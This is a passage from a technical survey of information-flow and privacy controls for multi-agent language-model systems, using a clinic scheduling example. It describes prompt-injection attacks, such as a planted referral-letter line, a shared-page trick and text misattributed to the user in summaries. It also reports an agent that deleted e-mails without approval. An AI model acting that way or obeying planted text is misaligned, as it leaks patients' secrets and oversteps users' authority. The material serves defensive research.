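These methods apply to programs and to the values that pass between calls to a model. Within a call, types do not record which facts the words of the model's reply came from. Odersky and colleagues point out that a run-time tracker loses its markers once a value enters a model's conversation as ordinary language. TACIT avoids the problem by keeping classified text out of the agent's context, whereas LLMbda allows the text into the context, which leads to label creep.

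The guarantee also holds only within the program, so a scheduler that runs as a separate service has to attach the labels again, as it would with FIDES.

Neither types nor wrappers help if the secret reaches the model outside the labelled data. Suppose the receptionist types "book Ruiz's hepatitis C follow-up", and the model writes:

```
scheduler.send("Book a hepatitis C follow-up for Ana Ruiz")
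```

TACIT would accept this line because the program never opens a classified value, and the compiler treats the quoted words as ordinary text that anyone may read. LLMbda could block the message, but only if someone had labelled the receptionist's request as containing a diagnosis. A program that a model writes in LLMbda inherits the label of the conversation that produced it.

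## Whether labels survive summaries and paraphrase

The receptionist's request caused a leak because it named the diagnosis in plain words without a label. Labeled text can also lose its label when a model rewrites it, and agents rewrite text constantly. They summarize records for one another, shorten notes before storing them, and compress their own history when their context fills up.

### One sentence, three rewrites

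Suppose the clinic filters its shared memory to block any note containing "hepatitis", "antiviral" or "virus". The orchestrator and the letter writer are both allowed to know Ruiz's diagnosis. They pass the doctor's note back and forth, each rewording it, and then one of them saves the result to the shared memory.

| Version | Text | Words the filter finds |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's note | Ana Ruiz has hepatitis C. Start twelve weeks of antiviral tablets. | "hepatitis", "antiviral" |
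| First rewrite | Ruiz is starting twelve weeks of antiviral tablets for her liver. | "antiviral" |
| Second rewrite | Ruiz needs tablets to clear a virus from her liver. | "virus" |
| Third rewrite | Ruiz should be rid of her liver bug after twelve weeks of tablets. | None |

Although no agent was trying to hide anything, the filter lets the third rewrite into shared memory, where the scheduler can read it and make a good guess at the diagnosis.

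Wu and Gong call this semantic laundering. They write T(t) for the set of restrictions on a text t, and φ for a model's rewrite of it. Laundering occurs when

T(φ(t)) ⊂ T(t)

so that the new text has fewer restrictions than the old one even though it means the same. The formula leaves out the condition about meaning, which is the hard part. If a rewrite really removes the diagnosis, then dropping the restriction is correct.

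In Wu and Gong's example, "Fixed critical bug in Project Titan authentication" becomes "Resolved authentication issue in flagship project" and then "Improved login security". They count the last version as laundered, but it no longer reveals that a project called Titan exists, so one could just as well argue that the rewriting has made it fit to publish.

### Where the system keeps the label

FIDES and similar systems keep the label outside the model, so all three rewrites would stay restricted, like the doctor's note, to the orchestrator and the letter writer. If the label is written into the text, as in "Confidential: letter writer only", a model can shorten it like any other words. The clinic's filter stores no label and infers one from the wording each time, so it fails once the wording changes enough.

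Labels held by the program have the opposite fault, because they would restrict "Improved login security" forever, which is how label creep starts. Some systems therefore check both the stored label and the text itself.

FlowSeal, the system in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, keeps a register of sensitive records and uses ordinary code to intercept every attempt to write or share something. When necessary, the code calls a separate model to compare the protected records with the proposed output. That model never receives the agent's conversation, so an outsider can't use the conversation to manipulate it.

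In one test, FlowSeal cut the leak rate for protected items from 52.2% to 0.5%, and the rate was at most 3.3% in every test. It scored 72.4% for usefulness on ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defences. These results concern secrecy, but they come from one personal agent dealing with outsiders. The comparison step also still relies on a model's judgement about wording, so a good enough paraphrase could get past it.

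### How Distributed Sentinel carries labels

Distributed Sentinel, which Wu and Gong published in April 2026, was designed for teams. Each agent has a companion program that intercepts its messages and tool calls. When the agent sends a message, the companion attaches a token with four parts:

- a pointer to an entry in the sending department's records
- a list of the kinds of restriction that apply
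- the rule itself, such as "no outside audience"
- the department's digital signature

In the Titan case, the token on the research agent's log points to the Titan entry. When the marketing agent tries to e-mail customers, its companion uses that pointer to send the yes-or-no query to the research department. The answer is no, so the e-mail is not sent.

This decision does not depend on the e-mail's wording, so the companion would stop "Improved login security" as surely as it would stop "Titan". The signature prevents anyone outside the research department from forging a token.

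### What the F1 score hides

Wu and Gong tested the system on the same 160 forbidden and 40 legitimate workflows they gave the eight models. They report F1, a score that combines precision and recall. The last row of this table is simple arithmetic added for comparison.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed Sentinel | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5.4, judging each action separately | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
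| Keyword rules | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Blocking everything | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

Distributed Sentinel's F1 fell to 0.53 without the tokens, the biggest drop from removing any one component, and to 0.62 without the yes-or-no query. The most direct evidence on laundering comes from 20 workflows that pass restricted data through several agents or tools. Distributed Sentinel caught all 20, GPT-5.4 caught 16 and the keyword rules caught 13.

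Despite its 93% precision, the system must have blocked 11 of the 40 legitimate workflows, or 27.5%, while the two rivals blocked none. Wu and Gong's results by category add up to 154 forbidden workflows caught. If those are 93% of everything the system blocked, it blocked about 166 workflows (154 ÷ 0.93), so 11 or 12 of them were legitimate. Only 11 is consistent with an F1 of 0.95.

F1 is barely affected by these wrongly blocked workflows because four-fifths of the 200 workflows are violations. Blocking all of them would have scored 0.89, higher than both rivals. In a real company most workflows are legitimate, and staff would probably switch off a control that blocked a quarter of them. The rate in practice might well be lower, since Wu and Gong wrote their legitimate cases to resemble the forbidden ones. The 24 professionals who reviewed a sample of the system's decisions guessed that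 it would block less than 2% of legitimate work, which looks optimistic.

The tokens may not account for all of the high recall either. Distributed Sentinel caught 36 more violations than GPT-5.4, and 19 of those were cases where someone infers a secret from indirect signals. The evaluation code Wu and Gong include has a separate rule for that category.

### The claim that no restriction can be lost

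Wu and Gong also offer a proof that laundering can't defeat their tokens. Let τ(d) be the restrictions that truly apply to some data d, and let π be the procedure that passes tokens on. They claim that for any rewrite φ,

π(τ(d)) ⊇ τ(φ(d))

The tokens on the rewritten text cover at least every restriction that should apply to it. Rewriting a text doesn't change which records it came from, and if it has several sources, the system takes the union of their restrictions. Hence "no constraint can be lost during propagation".

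That holds when the data already has the right token, as the proof assumes. In the actual system, a model has to read free text and decide which entry in the records the text refers to, so the label does depend on wording. Wu and Gong tested this step with GPT-5 mini on 20 cases. The model identified both the data and the recipient in all five cases that used exact names, but in only five of the eight that used a paraphrase. For instance, it took "comp data" to mean salaries instead of pay bands.

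Twenty cases are too few to give a reliable error rate, but they show where the weakness is. If the letter writer sends the third rewrite and its companion doesn't connect "liver bug" with Ruiz's diagnosis, the companion attaches no token, and later steps have no restriction to preserve.

Wu and Gong attribute most of the remaining violations to mistakes like this. When they put Distributed Sentinel behind eight models, between 3.1% and 6.2% of the forbidden workflows still went through, compared with 13.8% to 97.5% without it. The improvement is large but well short of what "no constraint can be lost" suggests.

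They then tried several models for the reading step, using text that an agent had written. A very small model trained for this step let through the fewest violations (2.9%), but it did so by attaching restrictions too freely. Its precision of 0.883 implies that the system blocked nearly half of the legitimate workflows.

The proof also depends on every output inheriting every token its agent has received, which brings back label creep. If the companion instead read each output to decide which tokens still applied, the companion itself could launder the text by dropping a token that still applied.

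Tokens also go no further than the companions do. The token is lost if a receptionist reads the third rewrite on a screen and types it into a new request, or if an agent saves the rewrite in a memory that stores only words.

### Reconstructing the flow afterwards

If a label has gone missing, an auditor can try to work out later where a text came from. *Ghost in the Agent*, also from April 2026, describes NeuroTaint, which reads the log of a finished run and looks for links between sources and sinks. It works in three stages:

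1. It builds a provenance graph, which records every tool call and every item that an agent stored or retrieved. NeuroTaint saves the graph between sessions, so a note that one agent stored on Monday is still linked to its source when another agent retrieves it on Thursday.
2. At each sink, it compares the outgoing text with every source that the graph connects to it. It looks first for a unique marker that it had added to the source, then for shared strings of characters, and then for similar meaning. To compare meaning, it converts each text to a list of numbers and measures how closely the two lists align. It also compares long documents piece by piece, because one relevant paragraph can get lost in a long page.
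3. If nothing matches, it runs a counterfactual test. A model reads the agent's history with the source replaced by neutral text, and judges whether the agent would still have taken the same action.

The second stage has a fair chance of linking "liver bug" to the doctor's note. The third stage is for implicit flows, such as the clinic's request for advance approval. It relies on a model's prediction of what the agent would have done, which is weaker evidence than rerunning the agent.

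The same paper introduces TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, text from an untrusted source reaches or influences a sink. NeuroTaint scored an F1 of 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES. It found 28 of the 30 flows that crossed between agents or sessions. Repeated paraphrase caused most of its misses, and it missed 7 of the 42 flows that went through several rewrites.

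NeuroTaint raised only 16 false alarms, but 14 of them came from scenarios in which the outgoing text shares a topic with the source without being derived from it. TaintBench has 14 such scenarios, so NeuroTaint got all of them wrong.

The clinic's messages nearly all concern the same few topics. If all 200 clean scenarios had been like those 14, and NeuroTaint had flagged them all, fewer than half of its alarms would have been real. Having another model review the flagged cases might help. When the researchers tried this with Claude Opus 4.6, it dismissed all 16 false alarms and kept 179 of the 187 real flows. However, they had asked it to decide whether the action was unsafe, not where the text came from.

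### Why the comparison with FIDES is uneven

NeuroTaint analyzes the whole log with plenty of time, whereas FIDES has to check a tool call before it runs. If the scheduler has already received Ruiz's diagnosis, an audit can reveal the leak to the clinic but can't undo it.

FIDES restricts anything that a source might have influenced, to avoid guessing whether it did. TaintBench counts such a restriction as an error if the source had no actual influence. Many of FIDES's 106 false alarms are therefore cases where it worked as designed.

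Two details of the test also favour NeuroTaint. FIDES flagged nothing in four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses and looks more like a faulty connection than a weak method. According to the paper, NeuroTaint also used a similarity threshold of 0.95 for safe controls instead of the usual 0.60. The stricter threshold makes false alarms less likely in the cases where they would occur.

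TaintBench measures trust rather than secrecy, since its sources are texts that an attacker may have written. To look for leaked secrets, the clinic could declare the patient database a source and messages to the scheduler a sink. The method should work for this too, but the experiments didn't cover it. For now, the clinic might keep its preventive controls and use an auditor to check whether they are working.

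### Rules that disappear from summaries

Besides labeled data, an agent's context can contain rules, such as "never tell the scheduler a diagnosis", which exist only as text. When the context fills up, the software typically replaces it with a summary, a step called compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that about one rule in three had disappeared after the first compaction, and about two in three after the tenth. In real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to avoid six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

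A confidentiality rule is an instruction about what to avoid, which is the kind that summaries drop. It may also have been stated only once, hours earlier. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes an agent that deleted ten e-mails without approval after its summary dropped a user's condition.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that summaries kept an average of 17% of users' constraints on one set of tests. Extracting the constraints in a separate step and pinning them to the context preserved most of them. On coding tasks, replacing old tool results with placeholders and leaving the rest of the context unchanged solved as many problems as summarizing did, and cost less. The survey concludes that rewriting the context causes more of the loss of constraints than shortening it does.

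Label tracking doesn't solve this problem. *Governance Decay* (2026) points out that systems which control how untrusted data spreads aren't designed to protect trusted rules from a lossy rewrite. A clinic running FIDES would keep the label on Ruiz's diagnosis even if its orchestrator lost the sentence about the scheduler. That loss would leave a clinic that relied on the sentence alone with no protection, but it would matter less with FIDES because the policy that checks messages is in code.

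These studies measured whether agents keep to users' instructions in general. None of the results above is a count of leaked secrets.

### Warnings that come loose from their claims

*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) used the term "semantic laundering" earlier for a problem of trust, in which a poorly supported claim gains authority by passing through a trusted interface. For example, if the billing agent guesses that Ruiz's insurer will pay and returns the guess as a tool result, the orchestrator may treat it like a fact from a database. Romanchuk and Bondar propose marking each tool by whether it observes the world, computes something from observations, or generates text. Their argument is conceptual, and they report no measurements.

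*Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, September 2026) tested whether a warning survives when models summarize or compress text. An agent's request included the claim that an action was authorized, with a warning that nobody had verified this. Summarizers lost the warning altogether in 10% to 13% of their outputs, and models that compressed notes for memory lost it in 36% to 90%.

Hu tested how losing the warning affected later decisions by asking other models to approve or refuse 40 risky actions, such as giving a contractor access to a dashboard. Removing the warning raised the approval rate from 5% to 60% with Llama 3.1 8B and from 9% to 98% with Qwen2.5-14B. After the request had passed through a real summarizer and a real memory step, three models approved between 57% and 81% of the risky actions. However, the warning had made these models more cautious in general, and with it in place Qwen2.5-14B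 also refused all 16 safe requests.

With a better summarizer that kept the wording of the warning 98% of the time, two models still approved 43% and 48% of the risky actions. The summary would state that the request "is authorized and within policy" and then add "Verification not available," so the reader could no longer tell which claim the warning qualified.

That applies to secrecy too, though only by analogy. If a summary of Ruiz's file ends with "some of this is confidential", the scheduler's orchestrator has kept the label but lost track of which facts it covers. Hu recommends storing the status as structured data attached to each claim, but did not build such a system. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* has some evidence that this works. Stored claims lost the limits on their use in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model, and keeping a label with each memory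 eliminated the resulting unauthorized actions.

### Who said it

A summary can also attribute text to the wrong speaker. *Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) compared nine coding agents in October. Five of them turn the whole conversation into plain text before summarizing it, so a hostile document can imitate the labels that show who is speaking. Those agents' summaries recorded an outsider's planted text as the user's own instruction in 87% to 100% of trials, depending on the agent. The other four store the speaker in a separate field that a document can't write to, and they never made this mistake in the trials.

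The second group's summaries often kept the planted text too, but identified it as something the agent had read in a document. Because the attack and the models were the same for all nine agents, this is the clearest evidence that where software keeps a label matters more than how careful the summarizer is.

Dabirsiaghi also tested a fix for agents that use plain text, in which ordinary code compares everything the summary attributes to the user with what the user actually typed. It caught 77% of the false attributions and wrongly relabelled 2% of legitimate content. A rule in the summarizer's prompt stopped only 13% to 25% of the false attributions.

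This result is also about trust. The clinic would need it if its orchestrator summarized a referral letter together with the receptionist's requests. The equivalent mistake for secrecy would be a summary that didn't preserve which record a fact came from, and therefore lost the list of agents allowed to read it.

### Influence that a classifier passes

A finished summary is convenient to check because it is short and there is only one. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, May 2026) tested this kind of check with toxic language. The study used 200 pairs of online discussions among agents, identical except that the first agent to reply was hostile in one and constructive in the other. Later agents worked from a running summary and the message they were answering. A classifier scored each text for toxicity from 0 to 1 and flagged scores of 0.5 or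 above.

Every summary passed, and those of the hostile discussions averaged just 0.09. Even so, the later agents' replies averaged 0.141 in the hostile discussions and 0.001 in the others, a gap of 0.140. The gap shrank to 0.097 when the agents saw only the summary, so some of it came from the message they were answering.

With GPT-4o-mini, the gap shrank to 0.0004 when the researchers removed toxic text before the summarizer read it, but 0.086 remained when they rewrote the finished summary instead. The effect varies by model. With Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was only about 0.015 before any clean-up.

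The study is about how agents behave and involved no secrets, but the clinic faces the same choice of when to intervene. If it lets a model summarize the doctor's note and then checks the summary, the check has to recognize "liver bug" as a diagnosis. If code removes the diagnosis and the prescription first, the summarizer has no diagnosis to reword, although it might still guess one from what remains.

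## Releasing information across a boundary on purpose

The letter writer still doesn't have the date for Ruiz's letter. Under strict tracking, only the orchestrator and the scheduler may read the booking, and the agents cannot loosen its label. Somebody has to decide that the letter writer may have the date and record that decision as a declassification.

Every working system has to declassify some information, because label creep would otherwise stop the clinic's orchestrator from booking anything. Hiding facts behind variable names only postpones the problem. The system still has to reveal part of a hidden fact when the orchestrator must act on it, for example to choose between a routine and an urgent slot.

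*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* reports a test of its FlowSeal system without releases, in which the content check refused every message to an unapproved recipient. Only 1.3% of the protected items leaked under attack, but the agent completed none of its ordinary tasks, even though those tasks required no secrets. The result is extreme because no recipient was approved in advance and the data's owners ignored requests for consent.

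### Who approves a release

*Agent libOS* (2026), which describes software for running agents, notes that researchers classify release rules by what may be released, who may release it, where and when. For the letter writer's date, the clinic could record:

> What: date and time of Ana Ruiz's visit, no other field
> Approved by: practice manager, standing rule 4
> From and to: scheduler's reply, to the letter writer
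> Purpose: appointment letter
> May go on to: Ana Ruiz
> May enter shared memory: no
> Expires: when the letter is sent

The practice manager approves the rule once, and ordinary code applies it to each patient. Requests that no rule covers go to a person. The orchestrator shouldn't approve releases because it tends to over-share, and the labels are partly meant to prevent that.

The orchestrator may also have read text planted by an outsider. Suppose a line in the referral letter claims that the scheduling desk must confirm each patient's diagnosis before booking. The orchestrator then asks to release the diagnosis to the scheduler and gives "booking" as the purpose. If the release tool accepts any plausible purpose, the attacker obtains the diagnosis through the clinic's own procedure.

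A release is robust if an attacker can't influence the decision to make it. Costa and colleagues point out that their trusted-action policy provides a form of robust declassification. At the clinic, code could decide from the table, or the orchestrator could request its releases before it opens the letter. If a person decides, code should show them the exact text and recipient, because the orchestrator's summary of the request might repeat the attacker's argument.

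### Limits that stay with the released text

Approving a message only controls who receives it first, and the letter writer could still copy the date into a shared note. In *MNC*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) describe a system for teams of agents that attaches a contract to each released item. The contract lists the purpose, the recipient, the permitted fields, an expiry time, the places the item may go next, and whether an agent may store it in memory. The application issues the contract, so the receiving agent can't write its own. Text derived from the item must have limits at least as tight as the item's.

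To measure the effect of these limits separately from the effect of the wording, the researchers sent identical text under different controls. They then tested forbidden later uses, such as forwarding a message or retrieving it after it had expired. When a system only rewrote the message, 99.9% of these uses succeeded. With contracts, 0.4% succeeded, and 99.6% of the authorized messages still arrived.

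A simpler monitor without the full contracts did nearly as well, at 0.8%, but it was much worse at limiting what the messages revealed. With the simpler monitor, an attacker who could read the agents' internal traffic guessed the secret 24.6 percentage points more often than one who saw only the public output. With the full contracts, the gap was 3.5 points, mainly because the agents sent short receipts instead of explanations.

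*Agent libOS* makes approvals narrower still. Each one covers a single release and is tied to the sender, the destination, the exact text, and the current versions of the source data and the policy. If the scheduler moved Ruiz's visit to Friday, the approval for Thursday would no longer apply. The system does not control what a recipient does after delivery, so whoever approves sending data to the insurer has to assume the insurer will keep it.

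### What to send in place of the secret

The clinic often has a choice between releasing a fact and releasing something made from it.

| Form | Example | What the recipient can still do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | The insurance number disappears | Any work that doesn't need it | The recipient may guess a replacement |
| Pseudonym | "Ana Ruiz" becomes "Patient 7F" | Tell patients apart | Reusing it links facts from different tasks |
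| Format-preserving encryption | HX-20417 becomes HX-86350 | Pass it through software that checks the format | Anyone with the key can reverse it |
| Added noise | A debt of $340 becomes $310 | Estimate its size | Repeated answers average out |
| Rewriting | "Hepatitis C follow-up" becomes "follow-up visit" | Read it as ordinary prose | The new wording may still reveal the fact |
| Fixed-format answer | "Specialist needed: yes" | Make one decision | Each answer reveals a little |

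An **identifier** can be encrypted or replaced with a pseudonym. Encryption that preserves the number's format works when a form would reject any other format. The clinic can give the key to the tool that contacts the insurer without giving it to any agent. This encryption is secure only if there are enough possible values. Ogundoyin and Ikram found that a three-digit credit score has too few, and the clinic's five-digit numbers probably do too unless code also encrypts the letters. A pseudonym is enough when agents only have to tell patients apart. Using a new one for each task prevents an agent from linking this month's notes to last month's.

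An **amount** can take noise if a rough figure will do. The usual method draws a random error from a Laplace distribution, which makes small errors common and large ones rare. For two possible amounts x and x′, the method guarantees that any published figure z satisfies

P(z | x) ≤ e^(ε|x − x′|) · P(z | x′)

A smaller ε gives more privacy but a larger error. If the clinic counts in hundreds of dollars and sets ε to 1, the average error is $100, and any published figure is at most about 2.7 times as likely for a debt of $340 as for one of $240. An agent that averaged 100 answers, each with fresh noise, could cut the typical error to about a tenth, so the clinic should draw the noise once and reuse the result. Ogundoyin and Ikram could test this method only on artificial numbers, because no value in their scenarios needed it. A billing agent that has to charge the exact sum could not use the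 noisy figure.

A **diagnosis** is the hardest to disguise because it has no format worth preserving and you can't add a small error to "hepatitis C". Agents can work out roughly what a pseudonym such as "Condition B" means once they have seen it next to a few liver appointments. The best options are to remove the diagnosis or to replace it with the decision that depends on it, such as the doctor's name and the length of the visit.

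Rewriting is a last resort. Ogundoyin and Ikram had a model rewrite 35 sensitive passages and a judge check the results. The judge accepted 27 on the first attempt, and the system removed the other eight after each failed three times. In one case, the judge counted "a pending legal matter" as disclosing a pending harassment lawsuit. An accepted rewrite can still leave clues, since *InferPriv* (2026) found that assistants' replies reveal far more through indirect cues than through direct statements, even when the prompt asks for privacy.

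### Ordering answers by how much they can carry

FIDES can record in a label that an answer has a fixed format. It ranks types of output by how much information they can hold:

yes/no → one of {a, b, c} → free text

The arrows work like those in Denning's lattice, and the type is joined separately from the security label. A yes-or-no answer combined with free text therefore counts as free text. A policy could let the orchestrator act on a yes-or-no answer to "Does this patient need a specialist?" but not on a free-text answer drawn from the same note.

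The same ordering can relax a trust label, and it is safer for that than for secrecy. An attacker who controls a yes-or-no answer can choose only between two outcomes, however many times the question is asked, but each answer to a new question reveals a little more of a secret.

The label doesn't record how many questions have been asked. Under Denning's two conditions, joining a label with itself returns the same label, so "yes/no" joined with "yes/no" is still "yes/no". The policy therefore treats the tenth answer about Ruiz as no riskier than the first. A clinic that uses this method for secrets needs to count the questions separately. There is also little evidence of how well the method works, because Costa and colleagues left the enforced output formats out of their AgentDojo tests, where most tasks didn't need them.

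### Counting bits

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit. Suppose the scheduler knows that Ruiz has one of 20 diagnoses, all equally likely, and may ask the orchestrator yes-or-no questions. Four answers can come out in 2⁴ = 16 ways, too few to distinguish 20 diagnoses. Five can come out in 2⁵ = 32 ways, which is enough. The scheduler asks whether the diagnosis is in the first half of the list, then halves what remains each time:

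20 → 10 → 5 → 3 → 2 → 1

One bit is a limit on the average, and a single answer can reveal more. "Is it hepatitis C?" carries only 0.29 bits on average, because the answer is usually no, but a yes settles the matter. A more useful limit concerns the chance that the scheduler's best guess is right. After k yes-or-no answers,

P(after) ≤ 2ᵏ × P(before)

when averaged over the possible answers, and of course never more than 1. With 20 equally likely diagnoses, the scheduler starts at 5%. One answer can raise that to 10%, two to 20%, and five to certainty. If the clinic will accept at most a 20% chance, it can afford two answers. An answer chosen from a list of n options multiplies the chance by up to n, so naming one of the clinic's twelve leaflets could take it from 5% to 60%.

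The starting probability matters as much as the number of questions. In a liver clinic where half the patients have hepatitis C, the scheduler starts with a 50% chance that any given patient has it, and one answer can be enough to infer the diagnosis.

The limit also has to cover all the agents together. If each of the three subagents receives two bits about the diagnosis, none of them alone has more than a 20% chance of guessing it. But if they pool their answers in shared memory, they have six bits, which can distinguish 64 possibilities and may be enough to identify the diagnosis. The clinic therefore needs one budget for each secret, shared by all recipients and carried over between sessions. A refusal should count against the budget if it depends on the secret, but repeating an identical answer to the same agent need not.

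### Budgets in practice

Measuring how much information an answer releases is harder for free text than for a yes or no. *Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026) describes an assistant in which a small local model holds the private text and a cloud model helps it write an answer. A ledger records the information each answer releases, in nats (about 1.44 bits each). In one test, the median answer released 10 nats, and a cap of 16 nats preserved most of the benefit of the cloud model's help on difficult questions.

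But the 16-nat cap is about 23 bits. Identifying one of 20 diagnoses takes only 4.3 bits and a five-digit insurance number takes 16.6, so an answer could disclose both and stay within the cap. The paper acknowledges that the cap is too loose to protect a short secret, and most of the clinic's secrets are short.

Xu and colleagues set a budget for the risk that released messages will reveal a secret. A program estimates how easily an attacker could infer the secret from everything released so far, and each new message reduces the budget by the amount it raises that estimate. They tested five budgets on teams running three small open models, with 600 runs for each budget.

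| Budget | Tasks completed | Attacker's gain over the public output | Runs where the agent declined to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 42.1% | 1.2 points | 24.6% |
| 0.2 | 49.2% | 2.1 points | 17.1% |
| 0.5 | 54.8% | 3.5 points | 9.4% |
| 1.0 | 56.7% | 4.8 points | 5.2% |
| 2.0 | 56.5% | 6.2 points | 4.7% |

Beyond a budget of 1.0, the extra disclosure brought no benefit. The exact figures are less certain, because the paper's main comparison gives the budgeted system a completion rate of 47.3%, which matches none of these rows. The amounts deducted from the budget are also only as accurate as the program that estimates the risk, whereas the bit limit for yes-or-no answers holds against any attacker.

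### Transforming values for each recipient

RECONS, Ogundoyin and Ikram's message filter of October 2026, chooses a transformation automatically. It handles each message in three steps:

1. **Detect.** Pattern matching and programs that recognize names look for protected values, and a language model looks for sensitive meaning.
2. **Decide.** Code checks whether the recipient may have each value.
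3. **Transform.** Permitted values pass unchanged. For the rest, RECONS encrypts identifiers, replaces names with pseudonyms and rewrites sensitive prose, and removes anything it can't transform safely.

In the earlier comparison of filters, RECONS leaked about as much as blanket removal but kept far more of the permitted disclosures. Nearly all its leaks came from values it failed to detect. Fewer than 2% of the values it did detect reached someone they shouldn't have, so improving the third step would prevent very few leaks.

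When the researchers replaced all the transformations with plain removal, the leak rate rose only from 29.25% to 29.59%. The case for encryption and pseudonyms therefore depends on whether agents work better with them than with the information removed, and the paper has no good measure of that. On its measure of preserved meaning, blanket removal scored 99.3% and RECONS 83.5%, but Ogundoyin and Ikram decline to treat this as evidence that removal is more useful.

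In the other comparison, the filter ignored the recipient and used one list of permitted fields for everyone. Leakage rose by about half a percentage point, to 29.81%, and the filter kept all the permitted disclosures. So most of RECONS's advantage over blanket removal came from having a list at all. But only 10 of the 405 scenarios had permitted disclosures, so this was a weak test of whether checking recipients helps. At the clinic, a single list would have to permit the diagnosis because the letter writer needs it, and the scheduler would then receive it too.

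Tool arguments don't name a receiving agent, so RECONS falls back on its general list for them, and it failed to hide 43.9% of the values it should have hidden in those arguments. A clinic whose scheduler writes to an outside calendar would need a separate rule for that tool.

### A checker that knows which records to look for

RECONS has to find secrets in a message without information about which ones the sender has read. FlowSeal, published in September 2026, gives its checker that information. Code tracks which protected records the agent has read and sorts the recipients of each outgoing message into three groups. Messages to trusted recipients go through, and messages to blocked ones stop. For anyone else, the checking model compares the message with the records the agent has read and replies only SAFE or BLOCKED, because giving a reason could reveal what the records contain.

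The records make it possible to catch disclosures in which the agent writes nothing confidential. In one attack, an outsider fills a shared page with true and false diagnoses and asks the agent to delete the wrong ones, which leaves only the true ones. This attack extracted 75.6% of the protected items from an agent whose prompt contained detailed rules about consent, and 2.3% from one with FlowSeal. On real Gmail and Notion accounts, it extracted 34.7% from an agent using PrivacyChecker and nothing from one using FlowSeal. In that test, PrivacyChecker could only advise the agent, while FlowSeal could block it, so the difference isn't all due to the records.

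The paper also proves that no protected record can reach an unauthorized recipient unless the checker wrongly returns SAFE. That exception covers the difficult cases, where an attacker might get a fact reworded or split it across several messages that each look harmless. In one failed run, the agent disclosed a health detail that nobody had registered, so the checker had nothing to compare it with.

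Unlike FIDES, FlowSeal leaves the final decision to a model, and its code only ensures that the check happens. *Agent libOS* is more cautious and lets a model block a release or send it for review, but never authorize one. The clinic could adopt that rule for diagnoses and let the checker approve less sensitive messages on its own.

A cautious defence can also withhold information that should be shared. The researchers tested legitimate requests too, with the data's owner told to consent whenever the agent asked. FlowSeal delivered only 32.7% of the items it should have, while four other defences delivered between 61.0% and 85.6%, partly because FlowSeal's agent asked for consent less often. At the clinic, patients could receive letters without their treatment instructions.

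The paper's text and pseudocode also handle consent differently, which matters to anyone building on the design. The text limits each approval to the records requested. In the pseudocode, however, an approved recipient joins the trusted group, and the code sends messages to that group before checking which records they contain. If the pseudocode were implemented literally, consent to send Ruiz's brother the time of her visit would also let the agent send him her diagnosis.

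### When there is no safe version

Sometimes the recipient's task depends on the secret. If the insurer asks why Ruiz needs antiviral tablets, the billing agent can't answer without her diagnosis. Xu and colleagues' system can then decline, ask the user to approve a wider release, or pass the job to a trusted broker, which does the private part and returns only a receipt or a failure code. The clinic's broker could complete the insurer's form from the medical record, send it, and return "submitted" to the billing agent.

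In 400 cases where the task needed evidence drawn from private data, agents that shared everything completed 86.5% of the tasks and exposed forbidden information in 58.4% of cases. With contracts alone, agents completed 68.4% and exposed forbidden information in 4.2%. Adding the broker and the budget raised completion to 80.4% and lowered exposure to 1.6%. The broker handled about two in five cases.

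The broker was much less helpful in longer tasks where agents had to keep planning together. The completion rate in those tasks fell from 56.7% with contracts alone to 37.8% with the broker and the budget, often because the coordinating agent didn't know what to do with the receipt. "Submitted" may be all the billing agent needs, but a coordinating agent planning Ruiz's next visit would also need to know when to expect the insurer's reply, so the clinic has to design the receipt as carefully as it designed the scheduler's form.

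## Agents that work out what they were not told

The clinic can decide exactly what to send the scheduler, but it can't control what the scheduler concludes from it. Labels, filters and release rules act on data that moves between agents, so they don't apply to a secret that an agent works out for itself.

Database researchers call this the inference problem. They met it in multilevel databases, which hold secret and unclassified entries together and show each user only the permitted ones. Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues, in *NCSC Technical Report*, a 1990s survey for the US National Computer Security Center, point out that the user who makes such an inference doesn't have to defeat any security mechanism. The leak comes from what the data means. They describe three strengths of inference, which at the clinic might look like this:

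- **Deductive.** The secret follows by logic. Only hepatitis C patients get Form 12, and the scheduler sees that Ruiz has one.
- **Abductive.** The secret follows if some plausible assumption holds. Ruiz is seeing a liver specialist and taking antiviral tablets, and the tablets are presumably for her liver.
- **Probabilistic.** The permitted data makes the secret more likely than the clinic is willing to accept.

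The survey treats aggregation as a separate problem, in which a collection is more sensitive than any item in it. A list of employees and a list of salaries may each be public, while the list that matches them is not. Designers can handle this case by labelling the match itself. Ashby and colleagues considered it much harder to control collections of many similar records, such as a year of one patient's appointments.

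### A three-hour slot

Suppose the clinic also treats cancer, which 2% of its patients have. It gives a weekly three-hour slot to 60% of those patients, for infusions, and to 1% of its other patients. The scheduler doesn't receive anyone's diagnosis, but it needs the length of each visit.

Out of 10,000 patients, 200 have cancer, and 120 of them get the long slot. Of the other 9,800, 98 get it. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a patient in one of these slots has cancer:

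P(cancer | slot) = (0.02 × 0.60) / (0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.01) = 0.012 / 0.0218 ≈ 55%

The booking alone has raised the probability that the patient has cancer from 2% to 55%. Every check passed because the clinic's table lets the scheduler read the length of a visit, and the message contained nothing else. If the scheduler then writes "probably a cancer patient" in a note, the software gives the note the same label as the booking, so anyone allowed to read the booking can also read the guess.

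Strict tracking would have prevented the inference by withholding the length of the visit from the scheduler. The length depends on the diagnosis, so it should inherit the diagnosis's label. But the scheduler cannot book the visit without the length, so the clinic has to release it, which lets the scheduler infer something about the diagnosis.

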